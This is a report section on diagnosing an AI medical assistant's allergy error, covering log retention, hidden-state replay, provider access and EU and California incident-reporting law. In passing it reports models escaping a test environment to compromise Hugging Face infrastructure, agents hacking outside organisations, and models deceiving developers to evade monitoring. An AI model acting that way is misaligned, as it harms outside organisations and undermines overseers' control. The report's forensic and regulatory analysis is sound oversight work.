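To diagnose the amoxicillin error, the hospital and the provider would need to keep:

- the exact model version, because a provider may update a model without changing its name
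- the full input as the model received it, after any shortening or summarising, with images at the resolution the encoder used
- the system prompt, which the hospital may never have seen
- the output of every tool
- the sampling settings and seed, and preferably the scores and random noise for each token
- the reply and the complete reasoning text.

Providers may delete these records quickly or never store them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing. A hospital might reasonably want such an agreement to protect its patients' privacy, but it would then have to keep its own logs. If a review discovered the amoxicillin error six weeks later, the provider could have no copy under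 either arrangement. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents would be more likely or more severe.

### Recomputing hidden states

An investigator can recompute the hidden states at every position by feeding the recorded prompt, reasoning and reply back through the same model, so the states don't need to be stored. With fixed weights, they depend only on the tokens. This works even if the original software sampled at random, because the recording includes the tokens it drew.

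Recomputing also saves a great deal of storage. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, storing every number in two bytes takes

32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token

or about 2.6 gigabytes for a record of 10,000 tokens. The tokens themselves take about 40 kilobytes.

The recomputed states will usually differ slightly from the originals because of the same rounding effects that can prevent an exact rerun. These differences should rarely change a probe's reading. If they reverse a close choice between two drugs, the investigator learns that the choice was close but not what decided it. They can also matter in models that send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, because a tiny difference can change which subnetworks process the token.

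A larger discrepancy can arise if the provider served a compressed version of the model, with its weights rounded to fewer digits, and the investigator replays the full version. The log should therefore include the numerical format and, ideally, the hardware and software. If the provider also stored the probability of each token the model generated, the investigator can compare those probabilities with the replay's. A close match is good evidence that the replay uses the right model and input.

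### Investigating without the weights

A hospital that uses a commercial model usually can't recompute anything, because only the provider has the weights. It can still run every test that needs only the prompt and the reply, such as moving the allergy or swapping the option letters.

These tests can identify an unlucky draw and give good evidence of missing knowledge or a slip, but they can't distinguish a perception failure from a reliance failure. Probing an open-weight model on the same record wouldn't show which of the two occurred in the original model, since two models can make the same error for different reasons.

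The hospital could ask the provider to run the internal tests, but the provider has an interest in the result. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings. For severe incidents, they propose that developers give investigators secure access to the model, either on site or through an interface that exposes its internals. The investigators would need technical support and the same model version and runtime environment as in the incident.

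### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents (European Commission, *Article 73*, text as of 27 July 2026). Providers must report as soon as they establish that a causal link between the system and the incident exists or is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that needs more time may submit an incomplete report first. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

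The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) applies the "but for" test to the causal link between an AI system and the harm. Indirect causes count, as in its example of an incorrect AI analysis of a medical image that leads a physician to a harmful decision. In the amoxicillin case, the assistant's recommendation passes the test if the patient wouldn't have received the drug without it. This depends on whether the doctor relied on the assistant or would have prescribed the drug anyway, so the provider doesn't have to establish why the model made the recommendation.

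Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance lists software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files as examples of such changes. Probing or patching a copy of the model probably doesn't break this rule, because the original stays intact. But the provider would probably have to inform the authorities before retraining the deployed model to see whether the error goes away.

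The duty may have little practical effect for now, because the definition of high-risk systems it depends on does not yet apply. The European Commission had announced that the duty would apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. The reporting duty itself remains in the Act, since an independent summary of the amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 73.

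Even then, Article 73 would cover little of the amoxicillin case if the assistant counted as a medical device, because for high-risk medical devices the article requires reports only of breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The patient's reaction would fall under the separate rules for medical devices.

General-purpose models have different rules. If the Act classes a model as posing systemic risk, its provider must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet the Act's safety duties. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the code must report an incident within two to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

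The code requires a root cause analysis. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which reproduces the requirement, the analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs. Probe or patching results would be relevant, but the requirement doesn't mention them. Ezell and colleagues examined an earlier draft and pointed out that the EU had not explained how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on. The final code, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, also commits signatories to keeping old versions of their model documentation for ten years after a model's release. This documentation is useful, but an investigator can't use it to rerun the model.

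Of the EU rules, the July 2026 amendment comes closest to requiring internal evidence. It lets the AI Office order companies to provide access to the AI systems it supervises, explain them and retain relevant data. The office could presumably use this power to obtain tests of a model's hidden states, but the amendment doesn't require companies to carry out such tests themselves.

Recent incidents have raised questions about what these rules cover. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable.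 What's going to change?*, 2026). By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described uncertainty over whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. The Commission was questioning both companies in November (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

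California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in 2025, requires less detail. Developers of the most advanced models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a short description, and states whether the incident involved internal use of the model. An allergy error would almost certainly not qualify, because the law focuses on catastrophic risks and loss of control.

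One of its categories does depend on the difference between a mistake and a misreport. It covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Evidence from hidden states could help a developer decide whether an event qualifies, but neither this law nor any of the EU rules requires such evidence.

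### How strong must the evidence be?

The strength of evidence an investigator needs depends on what they will do with the diagnosis. Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is right, B the benefit of acting on it if it is right, and C the cost of acting on it if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile if

p > C / (B + C)

Choosing the next test requires little evidence. If following a correct lead saves ten hours of work and following a wrong one wastes an hour, a lead is worth following whenever its probability of being correct exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A single probe reading or an unverified explanation from the model can be enough. The investigator only has to avoid later reporting such a lead as a finding.

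A repair costs more, but its success doesn't have to depend on the diagnosis. The hospital could install software that checks every recommended drug against the allergy list. This check would have stopped the amoxicillin prescription whether the model failed to register the allergy, failed to use it or named the wrong drug by a slip. The hospital can also test the repaired system on 300 new records. If it makes no allergy errors, its true error rate is probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would pass only about 5% of the time.

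The diagnosis matters more for errors that the check doesn't cover. If the model often fails to retrieve information from early pages, it may also overlook poor kidney function or a second drug that interacts with the first. Those risks would be much smaller if it had chosen the right drug but given the wrong letter. Before paying for a new model or more training, the hospital should test whether the suspected cause produces errors in other records.

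Assigning blame requires the strongest evidence, but who is to blame often depends little on what went wrong inside the model. A provider that knew its assistant neglected allergies in long records, and sold it to hospitals without a warning, is just as responsible for a failure of perception as for a failure of reliance. The provider's test results, the hospital's instructions to its staff and the doctor's opportunity to check the record usually matter more.

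The internal cause matters most when someone alleges a misreport, for example that the assistant represented the allergy as real but told the doctor there was none. Many civil courts accept a claim if it is more likely than not to be true. To judge whether a positive test result meets that standard, an investigator needs to know the test's error rates and how common misreports are, and nobody has measured either for misreports in a deployed medical assistant. The invented test for reliance failures would seem to meet the standard because 69% of its positive results are right, but that figure was calculated from known error rates and a known share of reliance failures.

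To support such an allegation, an investigator should have evidence that the model represented the allergy when it wrote the denial, and not only afterwards. They should also show that changing this representation changes the denial, and that a slip or a weak representation explains the results less well than the allegation does. Someone independent of the provider should be able to repeat the tests from the stored records. Without that evidence, the investigator can report that the assistant made a false statement about information in its input and that the cause remains unknown.
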